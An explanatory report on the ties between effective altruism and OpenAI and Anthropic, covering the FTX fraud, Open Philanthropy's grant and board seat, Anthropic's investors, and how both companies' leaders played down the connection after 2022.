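# How OpenAI and Anthropic Distanced Themselves from Effective Altruism after the Collapse of FTX

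## What effective altruism is and what the collapse of FTX did to its name

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. It supplied early money, staff and ideas to two leading AI companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors later proved that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran it and was EA's best-known donor, had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. Since the collapse, leaders and staff of both AI companies have denied a connection to EA or played it down.

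### From comparing charities to ranking AI risk

EA grew out of charity evaluation. Its founders proposed that donors compare charities by how much good each dollar does, and then give to the best ones. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of those founders, describes the aim as "doing good, better", a phrase that Vanham (2024), in *Effective altruism promises the greatest impact—but it has a fundamental flaw*, quotes before criticising the movement. Five organisations come up again and again in its history:

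- GiveWell researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective. Holden Karnofsky founded it in 2007 after leaving the hedge fund Bridgewater.
- Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker. It grew out of a 2011 partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025.
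- Giving What We Can runs a public pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences and its newsletter.
- 80,000 Hours gives advice on choosing a career that does good, and hosts a podcast.

Much of EA's reasoning rests on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's critical history *Empire of AI*, describes an early and influential use of it. In a 2013 paper, MacAskill argued that a graduate could do more good by taking a lucrative job, even a morally ambiguous one, and donating the money than by working for a charity. This advice became known as "earn to give". His example assumes that the donor can pay for two charity workers, that each works somewhere ten times as cost-effective as the charity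 the graduate would have joined, and that half the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. The donor then does forty times as much good (2 × 10 × 2). MacAskill considered these estimates conservative, while Hao considers them arbitrary. The result depends heavily on them, and falls from forty to eight if the better charities are only twice as cost-effective.

EA's founders chose among problems by asking how large each one was, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how far a little money or time would go towards fixing it. By 2018 MacAskill was naming three causes that scored unusually well: improving global health, ending factory farming, and reducing existential risk. The standard example in global health was cheap bed nets against malaria. Existential risk is the risk of events that could destroy humanity, and the ones he listed were pandemics, nuclear war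 and rogue AI.

The arithmetic that effective altruists apply to bed nets also applies to AI. If a danger had a 1-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of killing everyone this century, the expected loss among the eight billion people alive today would be eight million lives. If the future would otherwise hold a trillion more people, counting them would raise the expected loss to about a billion. Longtermism is the view that protecting this long-run future is a central moral priority, and a longtermist will often rank a small cut in the risk of extinction above a guaranteed benefit to people today. Longtermists must then compare the dangers with one another. EA researchers put the chance of a "major AI disaster" in the next century at 4%, according to Vanham. The field was also short of money. By the estimates in *Gods and Demons*, funding for EA-backed AI safety research averaged under $50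 million a year for the seven years before 2021, then passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022.

Readers can reject this argument at several points. Some philosophers deny that people who may never exist have the same claim on us as people who do. Others doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. This worry is serious because, with a trillion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them means an expected loss of a million lives, so a poor guess at a tiny probability can decide how causes rank. The case for funding AI safety also assumes that research done now will reduce the danger. Many people in EA reject the argument at an early step and give to malaria charities. The AI safety community (the researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI) overlaps with EA but includes many people who never joined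 it.

### Bankman-Fried's money and the fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried was the great success story of earning to give. He studied physics at MIT and wanted to be an academic until, by his own account, MacAskill won him over to the idea at lunch. He became a trader, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion in early 2022. That April he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that wanting to maximise one's impact "has pretty strong implications for what you end up doing" (quoted in The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF*, 2026). The writer Michael Lewis told the *Financial Times* that EA had drawn most of FTX's leadership together.

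In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its listed interests included the safe development of AI and effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried was the main source of the money, and MacAskill was on the fund's team of four. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first public update. FTX money had also bought a stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2022) found that $15 million had gone to Longview, an organisation that listed both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers.

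FTX had told customers that it kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's assets, but Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. He had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, and he spent the money on investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. Prosecutors put the customers' losses at over $8 billion. He also defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of more than $1.3 billion. After a month-long trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that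 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, while FTX was collapsing. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Groups that had planned around a promised grant had to look for the money elsewhere.

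People disagree about how far EA's ideas were to blame. Isaac Getz, a business-school professor whom Vanham interviewed, argued that the movement calculates the best use of a donation but ignores how the donor's company made the money. That seems a fair description of the earn-to-give argument, at least as stated above, which treats the job only as a source of income. It doesn't follow that the argument led anyone to steal. Lewis's remark is much stronger evidence of what FTX's leaders believed than of why the fraud happened.

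### What happened to the name

*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, provides the best early evidence on EA's own members. Working with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the group surveyed 1,312 people in the movement about FTX in December 2022, a few weeks after the collapse. On average, their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the crisis. About 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were now less likely to associate themselves with EA in public.

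Members' new doubts were mostly about EA's organisations and people. The crisis had given 58% of members concerns about EA's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the organisations' leaders. Only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles, and 66% said they had none. So a large minority was backing away from the label while most members still held the ideas. The survey probably missed many people who had already left in disgust. When Rethink Priorities asked members again a year later, trust in the main organisations had slipped slightly further, and 46% wanted more change in response to FTX than they had seen.

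In the 2022 survey, respondents who prioritized longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less troubled by the crisis than those who prioritized global poverty, and less inclined to drop the EA label. OpenAI and Anthropic drew on the longtermist wing. If their staff resembled the longtermists in the sample, private disillusionment with EA would explain rather little of the distancing, and outside pressure might explain more. This is only a guess, because the survey did not single out people who worked at AI companies.

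Most of the public had no opinion of EA for FTX's collapse to change. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults, and 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When respondents had to explain EA in their own words, the estimate dropped to 1–2%. Of those who could explain it, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. FTX did have some effect on opinion among people who met this stricter test of awareness. Those who knew of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who didn't, though the two groups may differ in other ways, so FTX may not account for the whole gap. When the researchers described EA to people who had never heard of it, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively.

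Neither survey reports separately on the engineers, investors and reporters who surround the AI companies, whose opinions would matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic. They probably know EA far better than the average American, since awareness was higher among people who were younger, richer or had attended elite universities. The evidence about this group's views is mostly testimony. According to *Gods and Demons*, EA went out of fashion in the tech industry as quickly as it had come in, and many people dropped their affiliation, but the movement's social networks, values and vocabulary continued without the label.

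EA has since shown signs of recovery, though the most positive come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has an interest in reporting them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after declining in 2023 and 2024, and judged that EA's public image had at least stabilised. It also described a job candidate who had been reluctant to have EA on her résumé but later changed her mind and applied to the Centre itself. In August, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) still described the movement as recovering from FTX. In November, Netflix released a drama about Bankman-Fried titled *The Altruists* (Doherty (2026), in *The True Story Behind 'The Altruists' and the FTX Scandal*). In an opinion piece on 5 December, the economist Elizabeth Scharpf accused Silicon Valley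 of using EA to launder its morals and pointed out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy (Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*).

### Five things a speaker can deny

In this report, a disavowal is any public statement that denies or plays down a connection to EA. Such statements are hard to assess because "I have nothing to do with effective altruism" can mean at least five things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

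| What the speaker denies | In plain words | What would help to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | "I don't call myself an effective altruist." | The speaker's own earlier statements |
| Community | "I'm not one of that crowd." | Conferences, friendships, a Giving What We Can pledge |
| Belief | "I don't agree with their ideas." | Essays, interviews, the causes the speaker supports |
| Institutional ties | "I have no links to their organisations." | Grants, investments, jobs, board seats |
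| A shaped employer | "EA didn't make this company what it is." | Early funders and hires, the founders' histories, the company's rules |

EA has no membership roll, so it is nearly impossible to refute someone who denies being an effective altruist. People can share most of the movement's ideas and know many of the people in it but still decline the name, and some call themselves "EA-adjacent" instead. Many institutional ties to the movement, however, are documented, meaning that anyone can check them in a record.

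In an invented case, Ruth runs safety research at an AI company. Open Philanthropy paid for her doctorate, she spent two years on the staff of 80,000 Hours, and she now sits on the board of a charity that the Centre for Effective Altruism funds. She has never liked or used the label "effective altruist." When a reporter asks whether she has links to the EA movement, Ruth replies, "I'm not an effective altruist." Her reply is true, but the reporter naturally takes it as an answer to the question and concludes that she has no links. The same reply would have misled nobody if the question had been "Are you an effective altruist?" Ruth may think of EA as an identity, in which case she answered sincerely, but the reporter still comes away with a false belief.

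A grant shows who paid whom, but it is weak evidence of what the recipient believes. Rethink Priorities faced this problem when deciding which organisations to count as "EA-related" in its 2025 survey. It included OpenAI, citing EA's links with AI safety and reports that current or former board members had acted on EA principles, but noted that the term did not imply official affiliation or endorsement in either direction.

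## How OpenAI and Anthropic were tied to effective altruism before November 2022

EA money reached OpenAI two years after it started, while Anthropic had it from its first announced investment round. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2017. Anthropic began after Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's GPT-3 project, left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and a handful of colleagues. A Big Technology profile of Amodei (2025) traced the split to long disputes with OpenAI's leaders over matters such as when to release models and how to deploy them.

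Both companies' ties to EA funders are well documented. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the OpenAI grant, and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant on the same terms. Anthropic named the main investors in its first round (Anthropic, 2021) and in its second, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates to 29 April 2022.

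| Date and recipient | Amount | Named funders | Formal power that came with it | Main record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2017, OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | A board seat for Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021, Anthropic | $124 million in total | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave, Eric Schmidt | None announced | Anthropic |
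| April 2022, Anthropic | $580 million in total | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Jim McClave | For Bankman-Fried, non-voting shares and no board seat, by Dario Amodei's later account | Anthropic |

### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend as it chose, and a board seat for Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from what the $30 million paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy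 problems, and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy justified the grant on expected value, since it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety a more respectable subject for them to work on.

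The grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group in Berkeley, got $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much over the same length of time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

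The grant was probably less important to OpenAI's budget. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources, and gave this as a reason for being comfortable with the grant's size. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement, with each side vouching for the other, but this is only his guess. The grant is poor evidence that OpenAI depended on EA for money, and much better evidence that EA's main funder had a voice in OpenAI's governance.

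Open Philanthropy's account ends with "relationship disclosures" that describe the most personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also said it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It didn't name those advisers, so this doesn't show that Amodei or Christiano recommended their own employer. The disclosure is strong evidence of the personal ties because Open Philanthropy published it at the time, even though it could make the funder look less impartial, and OpenAI staff reviewed the page first.

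Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), so he had left before FTX collapsed. Two other directors with EA connections, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were still on the board when it collapsed. It is harder to establish whether Karnofsky changed anything at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but in 2017 it could only describe what it hoped for.

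### Anthropic's investors and board

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round, is a cofounder of Skype and has long funded work on existential risk. That places him in the AI safety community, but whether he is also an effective altruist depends on how the term is defined. Moskovitz is more clearly one, since he and his wife supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. But Anthropic named Moskovitz himself as the investor, not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The record therefore supports the claim that EA's largest living funder bought shares in Anthropic, but not that Open Philanthropy gave the company a grant.

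Some investors in that round had no obvious link to EA. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Big Technology that he had almost no data to go on and invested because he thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist. He expected Anthropic to be "a very interesting research lab". Anthropic published only the round's total of $124 million, so the announcement doesn't show how much came from EA donors.

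Anthropic, which had around 40 employees at the time, named six investors in its second round. Three of them were Bankman-Fried and two of his senior colleagues, Ellison (who ran Alameda) and Singh (FTX's head of engineering). News reports put FTX's investment at $500 million. If all of that went into the $580 million round, FTX supplied about 86% of the round and about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had announced raising since its founding.

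Sources disagree about the date and the size of the stake:

- The Block dates the investment to October 2021, six months before Anthropic announced the round. FTX may have committed the money well before the announcement.
- Big Technology gives the stake as 13.56% of the company, while FTX's bankruptcy filing in early 2024, as The Block reported, put it at 7.84%.

Both percentages can be right, because existing holders own a smaller fraction of a company after it issues new shares. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but only 8% after the company sells 25 new shares to others. Anthropic raised a lot of money between 2022 and 2024. Unchained adds that the lower figure was "fully diluted", meaning it counted shares that people had a right to receive later as if they already existed.

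The powers that came with Bankman-Fried's stake matter more than its exact size. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety. But Amodei had also seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. On this account, FTX had a large claim on Anthropic's future value but no formal say in its decisions. Nearly three years after the collapse, Amodei had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. However, the type of share is a matter of legal record that later buyers would have checked, so inventing it would have been risky. FTX could still have had influence without votes, since a young company has reason to listen to whoever supplies most of its money.

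FTX's bankruptcy estate later arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the largest buyer was a company tied to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, which took nearly $500 million worth. Owning a stake in Anthropic does not show that the company shares the owner's beliefs, and this applies to FTX as well as to the Abu Dhabi buyer. But Anthropic itself accepted Bankman-Fried as the lead investor in a funding round, and according to Amodei, his interest in safety was part of his appeal. The investment is therefore some evidence of shared concerns about AI, though not of a shared commitment to EA as a whole.

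Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also sat on Anthropic's board. According to Open Philanthropy's staff page, he joined the grant-maker in 2015 and came to lead its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Before joining, he was executive director of MIRI. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that he had decided to leave the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. It is unclear when he joined the board, so he may have done so after FTX collapsed.

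While Muehlhauser was on the board, his seat carried more formal power than Bankman-Fried's large investment, because directors vote on a company's major decisions. He held the seat while working at Open Philanthropy, which is direct evidence of an institutional overlap but doesn't show that Open Philanthropy told him how to vote.

### The Amodeis and Amanda Askell

Dario Amodei's connection with the people who built EA began before either company existed. In June 2010, when he was a graduate student in physics at Princeton, GiveWell published his *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* on its blog. The post explains how he chose where to direct the $10,000 he had given through GiveWell in 2009. He had been giving to organisations in the developing world since 2006 and had come across GiveWell in 2008 through an economics blog.

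Amodei narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines, and Stop TB, which funds tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant's death for about $545, and that Stop TB averted a death, usually an adult's, for between $150 and $750. Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, which made Stop TB more cost-effective by his values. He gave to VillageReach anyway, because he could follow its vaccines from delivery through refrigeration to the clinic. Stop TB gave its drugs to governments, and he couldn't see what happened at each later step. He also wanted to reward a small charity for careful work and hoped others would notice. He expected the donation to save about 20 children.

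Karnofsky and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who had recently started Giving What We Can, then argued in the comments about whether Amodei had weighed adults' and children's lives correctly. Karnofsky cited surveys in which people valued a young adult's life more highly. Ord replied that a child who survives will normally live through the adult years too, so counting years of life favours saving the child.

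This post is unusually good evidence of how Amodei thought in 2010, because he signed it, explained his reasoning at length and had the final word on its content. He compared charities by their results and treated the choice as a serious research problem, as effective altruists do. But the post is about global health and contains nothing about AI or the long-run future. It also predates the name "effective altruism", which the movement's founders chose in late 2011.

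Amodei also took the Giving What We Can pledge, and the encyclopedia article *Giving What We Can* lists him among the pledge's notable signatories. People who criticised Anthropic's statements about EA in 2025 reported that he was the 43rd person to sign and that Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and works on Claude's character, was the 67th. Both claims can be checked against Giving What We Can's official list, *A powerful community of effective givers*, which numbers members in order and gives the month each one joined.

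Giving What We Can (2019) counted 23 members at the launch in November 2009, and Giving What We Can's *Our History* gives a total of 64 within a year. If Amodei's and Askell's reported numbers are correct, Amodei signed during the first year and Askell later. Both would have joined a very small group, whose first 18 members included Ord, MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer. More than 11,000 people have now made the lifetime pledge.

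An old pledge refutes a signatory's later claim never to have had anything to do with effective altruism. The promise is for life, so it doesn't end the way a job does. But a signature from 2010 doesn't show that the signatory considers himself an effective altruist today, because a person can keep the promise while disliking the community or rejecting its views on AI. It also doesn't show how much he has given.

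By March 2017 Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, one of EA's central figures. The advisory role is stronger evidence of his ties to EA, because Open Philanthropy was relying on its technical advisers' judgement about AI. Sharing a house shows that he and Karnofsky were in regular contact, but they may still have disagreed.

Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky married later in 2017. He now works at Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. The marriage makes it very likely that she knew a good deal about EA, but it is weak evidence of what she believed, because people often marry someone whose views they don't share. The couple's wedding website is more direct evidence. According to critics who quoted it in 2025, the couple wrote there that they were both "excited about effective altruism". If the quotation is accurate,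 it shows her own view at the time, but not whether she still held it five years later.

Askell was once married to MacAskill, which is similarly limited evidence of acquaintance with EA. Her academic work bears more on ideas. Her doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (New York University, 2018), is about comparing possible worlds that contain infinitely many people. Adding up everyone's wellbeing doesn't work for such worlds. If the same people live in two worlds, and each has a wellbeing of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, the first seems plainly better, but both totals are infinite. The Pareto principle ranks a world higher if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off, which puts the first world above the second. Askell showed that this principle and a few other plausible assumptions together imply that a great many infinite worlds can't be ranked against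 each other.

Many effective altruists care about such problems because longtermist arguments add up wellbeing across enormous populations. Her result casts doubt on that kind of addition, though, and philosophers outside EA study the same questions. The thesis shows that she shared an interest with people in the movement, but her pledge is better evidence that she had joined it.

### Shared ideas about AI

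In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", including in their concern about the risks of advanced AI. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published material that allowed for secrecy, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

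That description comes from a funder that had just decided to support the group, so it is likely to be somewhat generous. OpenAI staff reviewed the text, which gives it a little more weight. Even if it is accurate, it shows agreement only about AI risk, not about the rest of EA, such as how much people should give or which charities deserve the money. Open Philanthropy expected further disagreements because the two sides had started from different assumptions.

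EA's influence on Anthropic is also hard to separate from that of the wider AI safety community. Amodei has explained his own motives without crediting EA. He told Big Technology that he moved from physics to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and then to AI because biology seemed too complex for human researchers to master alone. His interest in AI safety grew later, while he was working at Google, where he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave.

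None of this conflicts with the GiveWell post, which he wrote during the same years at Princeton. He could have come to AI through biology and still have learned from EA how to think about doing good. The evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed, and it is weaker than the evidence on funding, which includes sums and dates that can be checked. Big Technology judged that the movement and the company "were close" when Anthropic was raising its early funds.

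Despite its close ties to EA, Anthropic did not present itself as an EA company. Its announcements of the 2021 and 2022 funding rounds describe research on making AI systems safe, steerable and easier to understand. Neither mentions effective altruism, even though the second names Bankman-Fried as lead investor. The company was already describing its purpose without the label six months before FTX collapsed, so leaving EA out of a later announcement would not be a change, but explicitly denying the connection would be.

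## The first denials, November 2022 to October 2023

FTX's balance sheet, which became public in November 2022, listed a $500 million investment in Anthropic. Anthropic had named Sam Bankman-Fried as an investor that April, but few people outside the industry had any reason to notice. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), the balance sheet made Anthropic's relationships with effective altruists "very public". Within a year both Amodeis had rejected the EA label. Sam Altman's best-documented remarks from the same period are about AI safety thinkers, so they are harder to count as denials.

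### The shares in FTX's estate

FTX's stake in Anthropic kept the two companies connected, whether or not Anthropic talked about Bankman-Fried. When FTX went bankrupt, administrators took control of its assets to raise money for its creditors. For more than a year, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders was therefore the estate of a company at the centre of a fraud case. Dario Amodei later said the shares carried no votes, but the estate would have to sell them eventually, and anyone writing about how much FTX's customers might get back had a reason to mention Anthropic. Vox noted the irony that these customers now had a strong interest in Anthropic's success, because more valuable shares would cover more of the roughly $8 billion that FTX owed.

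In March 2024, the estate agreed to sell most of the shares to two dozen institutional investors for $884 million, according to court filings of 22 March reported by CoinDesk (2024). The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, took 16,664,167 shares for about $500 million, or $30 each. It belongs to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. According to Blockworks, the trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million of the shares, and funds managed by Fidelity just over $44 million.

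The $884 million deal covered two-thirds of the stake, according to Unchained. At that price, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, and the third that the estate still held was worth about $440 million. FTX had paid $500 million for all of it. If the stake was 7.84% of Anthropic, according to the figure in FTX's bankruptcy filing, the buyers were valuing the company at roughly $17 billion. Investors had valued it at $4.1 billion in March 2023. The sale price equaled about 11% of the $8 billion that FTX owed, so the investment turned out quite well for the people whose money Bankman-Fried had taken.

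By the time of the sale, Anthropic had found much larger backers. Google had invested about $400 million, and in September 2023 Amazon invested an initial $1.25 billion, with an option to raise that to $4 billion. Vox calculated that Anthropic had raised at least $2.7 billion by then. FTX had supplied about 71% of the funding Anthropic had announced by April 2022, but its share was now under a fifth. Anthropic needed EA donors less and had more reason to care what large commercial investors thought. That could explain some of the distancing without any change of belief, though this is an inference from the timing.

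A couple of weeks before Anthropic closed a $450 million funding round in 2023, Daniela Amodei told Vox that if investors cared only about returns, "we just might not be the right company for them to invest in". She was explaining Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives a company some protection if shareholders sue it for not maximising profit. The founder of any company with a social mission might well have said the same, whether or not they were an effective altruist.

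### Altman and the AI safety thinkers

In early 2023, Altman argued with people who worry about AI, though he agreed they had reason to worry. In one interview, excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about their own minds than they intend when they describe what advanced AI will be like. He was more concerned about accidental misuse than about an AI waking up and deciding to be evil, which he did not expect. In the same answer, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and called for much more work on safety and alignment.

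Altman gave his reasons at more length that April, when the journalist Bari Weiss interviewed him for her podcast, Honestly. Weiss read out a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who expects a superhumanly intelligent AI built under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. She asked why some of the smartest people in tech were "this hyperbolic". Altman said that he liked Yudkowsky and was grateful he existed, but that nobody could solve the safety problem "in a vacuum", without hands-on work on real systems.

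Altman's evidence was the field's record of prediction. He said that as recently as 2016 or 2017, many leading safety thinkers doubted that deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind ChatGPT) would work. Some who thought it would expected progress to come from AI agents that learned by playing games. The standard view had also been that by the time anyone built a system as capable as GPT-4, people would either have solved alignment or be dead. Neither had happened, and Altman thought language models had properties that made safety easier. This is a reasonable criticism of forecasts about how AI would develop, but it is weaker as reassurance about later systems, since people who were wrong about GPT-4 could still be right about something much more capable.

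Altman also discussed the March 2023 open letter, in which thousands of signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the edited text that The Free Press published, he disagreed with almost all of the letter's mechanics but agreed with its spirit, and he proposed safety standards and external audits instead. On the podcast he expressed "love and appreciation for all of the doomers", because he thought talking about the dangers early could help get regulation in place before a catastrophe.

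Altman did not disavow EA in this exchange. Weiss asked him about Yudkowsky, the letter and the risk of extinction, and neither of them mentioned effective altruism. Altman rejected a confident prediction of doom, which many effective altruists also reject. A listener who knew the field might still have heard some criticism of EA in his answer, since Vox counts Yudkowsky among the movement's influential figures.

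A further difficulty is that Altman may never have belonged to EA. The documented ties from OpenAI's early years are those of the organisation and some of its directors and researchers. Open Philanthropy did call OpenAI's leaders "value-aligned" in 2017, but it was describing their views on AI. According to *Gods and Demons*, many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents of EA, while people in the industry were unsure where Altman stood. Some remembered him seeming sympathetic at times to the "Doomers", meaning EA and the wider AI safety community. Others remembered him sounding like a "Boomer", the nickname for supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible that began as a joke at EA's expense. More charitable observers placed him in the middle, with the hard job of representing everyone at his company.

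People would hardly have been so unsure about Altman if he had called himself an effective altruist. His remarks in early 2023 therefore look more like an outsider's disagreement than a departure from the movement.

### The Amodeis and the New York Times

The Amodeis had been much closer to the movement, and they did address the label. In July 2023, as Anthropic was releasing Claude 2, the technology columnist Kevin Roose published a long feature on the company in the *New York Times*. He reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei rejected the effective altruist label but said they were sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas. Roose also wrote that Anthropic and many of its employees had distanced themselves from EA after Bankman-Fried's fall. He paraphrased the Amodeis and did not include their exact words or the question that prompted them.

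The Amodeis rejected the effective altruist label, but what they said about their beliefs was closer to an admission than a denial. This may not have been a reversal, because they had never publicly embraced the label. They had come fairly close, though, if critics are right about Dario's early Giving What We Can pledge and Daniela's wedding website. Someone who heard only that they rejected the label would probably have thought they had much less to do with EA than they did.

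Roose also told his readers about Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and Dustin Moskovitz's investment. He found so many ties that they were hard to keep track of. Because his readers had these facts, the Amodeis' answer could have misled few of them.

He also said that some employees at the office wore clothing from EA conferences, and that some talked about "x-risk" (existential risk) or the Shoggoth, a tentacled monster that people in AI use as a joking image of what a language model is like underneath its friendly manner. The clothing is better evidence of a connection to EA than the vocabulary, since it suggests that the wearer had been to a conference or was close to someone who had. *Gods and Demons* describes how the AI safety community's terms spread through the industry in 2021 and 2022, so by 2023 an engineer could easily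 have picked them up without meeting an effective altruist.

In a feature first published on 17 July 2023 and later updated, a Vox reporter who had visited Anthropic's offices wrote that the company "does not identify as an effective altruist company" but that effective altruism "pervades its ethos". When he walked in, he recognised several people from EA Global, the movement's main conference series, including Anthropic's cofounder Chris Olah, the philosopher Amanda Askell and Avital Balwit, who led communications. The reporter had attended those conferences himself as a journalist, so attendance alone doesn't make someone a member of the movement.

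He disclosed that his section of Vox had financial ties to the people he was describing. It received grants from the foundation of James McClave, an investor in Anthropic, and had accepted one from Bankman-Fried's family foundation for a project that was put on hold after the collapse. These connections probably helped him recognise people. They might also have made him gentler on the movement, although the feature gives plenty of space to Anthropic's critics.

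Dustin Li, an engineer at Anthropic, is a more informative case than any of the sightings. He had worked in disaster response, deploying to areas hit by hurricanes and earthquakes. After consulting 80,000 Hours, the EA careers group, he concluded that he might do more good at an AI company and changed careers. EA's reasoning directly affected who worked at Anthropic, whether or not Li called himself an effective altruist. This is a single case, and the feature doesn't include a count of colleagues who had come the same way.

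The Amodeis still found some EA ideas sympathetic, and Dario Amodei gave Roose an argument that at least resembles EA reasoning. If everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, he argued, only people who ignored the concern would build it, and the result would be worse. William MacAskill's case for earning to give also depends on what would happen if a conscientious person turned down a job. But the resemblance is weak evidence of EA's influence, because Altman made much the same argument to Weiss. He said that AI ought to be a government project, but that it was far better for OpenAI to build it than to wait for the Chinese government to do so. Roose found Amodei's thought experiment less convincing than his other arguments, partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition intensifies.

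Many effective altruists shared that doubt, and some of the distance between the movement and Anthropic came from their side. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a longtime member of the EA community, was circulating a private assessment of what good a person could do by working at Anthropic, based on conversations with its staff. She worried that wanting to be known as a top AI lab would push the company to release more advanced models. Others feared that needing to keep growing would lead it to hire people who cared less about safety. Anthropic's staff could therefore have had reasons unrelated to FTX for avoiding the label, such as not wanting to answer for a movement in which many people disapproved of their employer.

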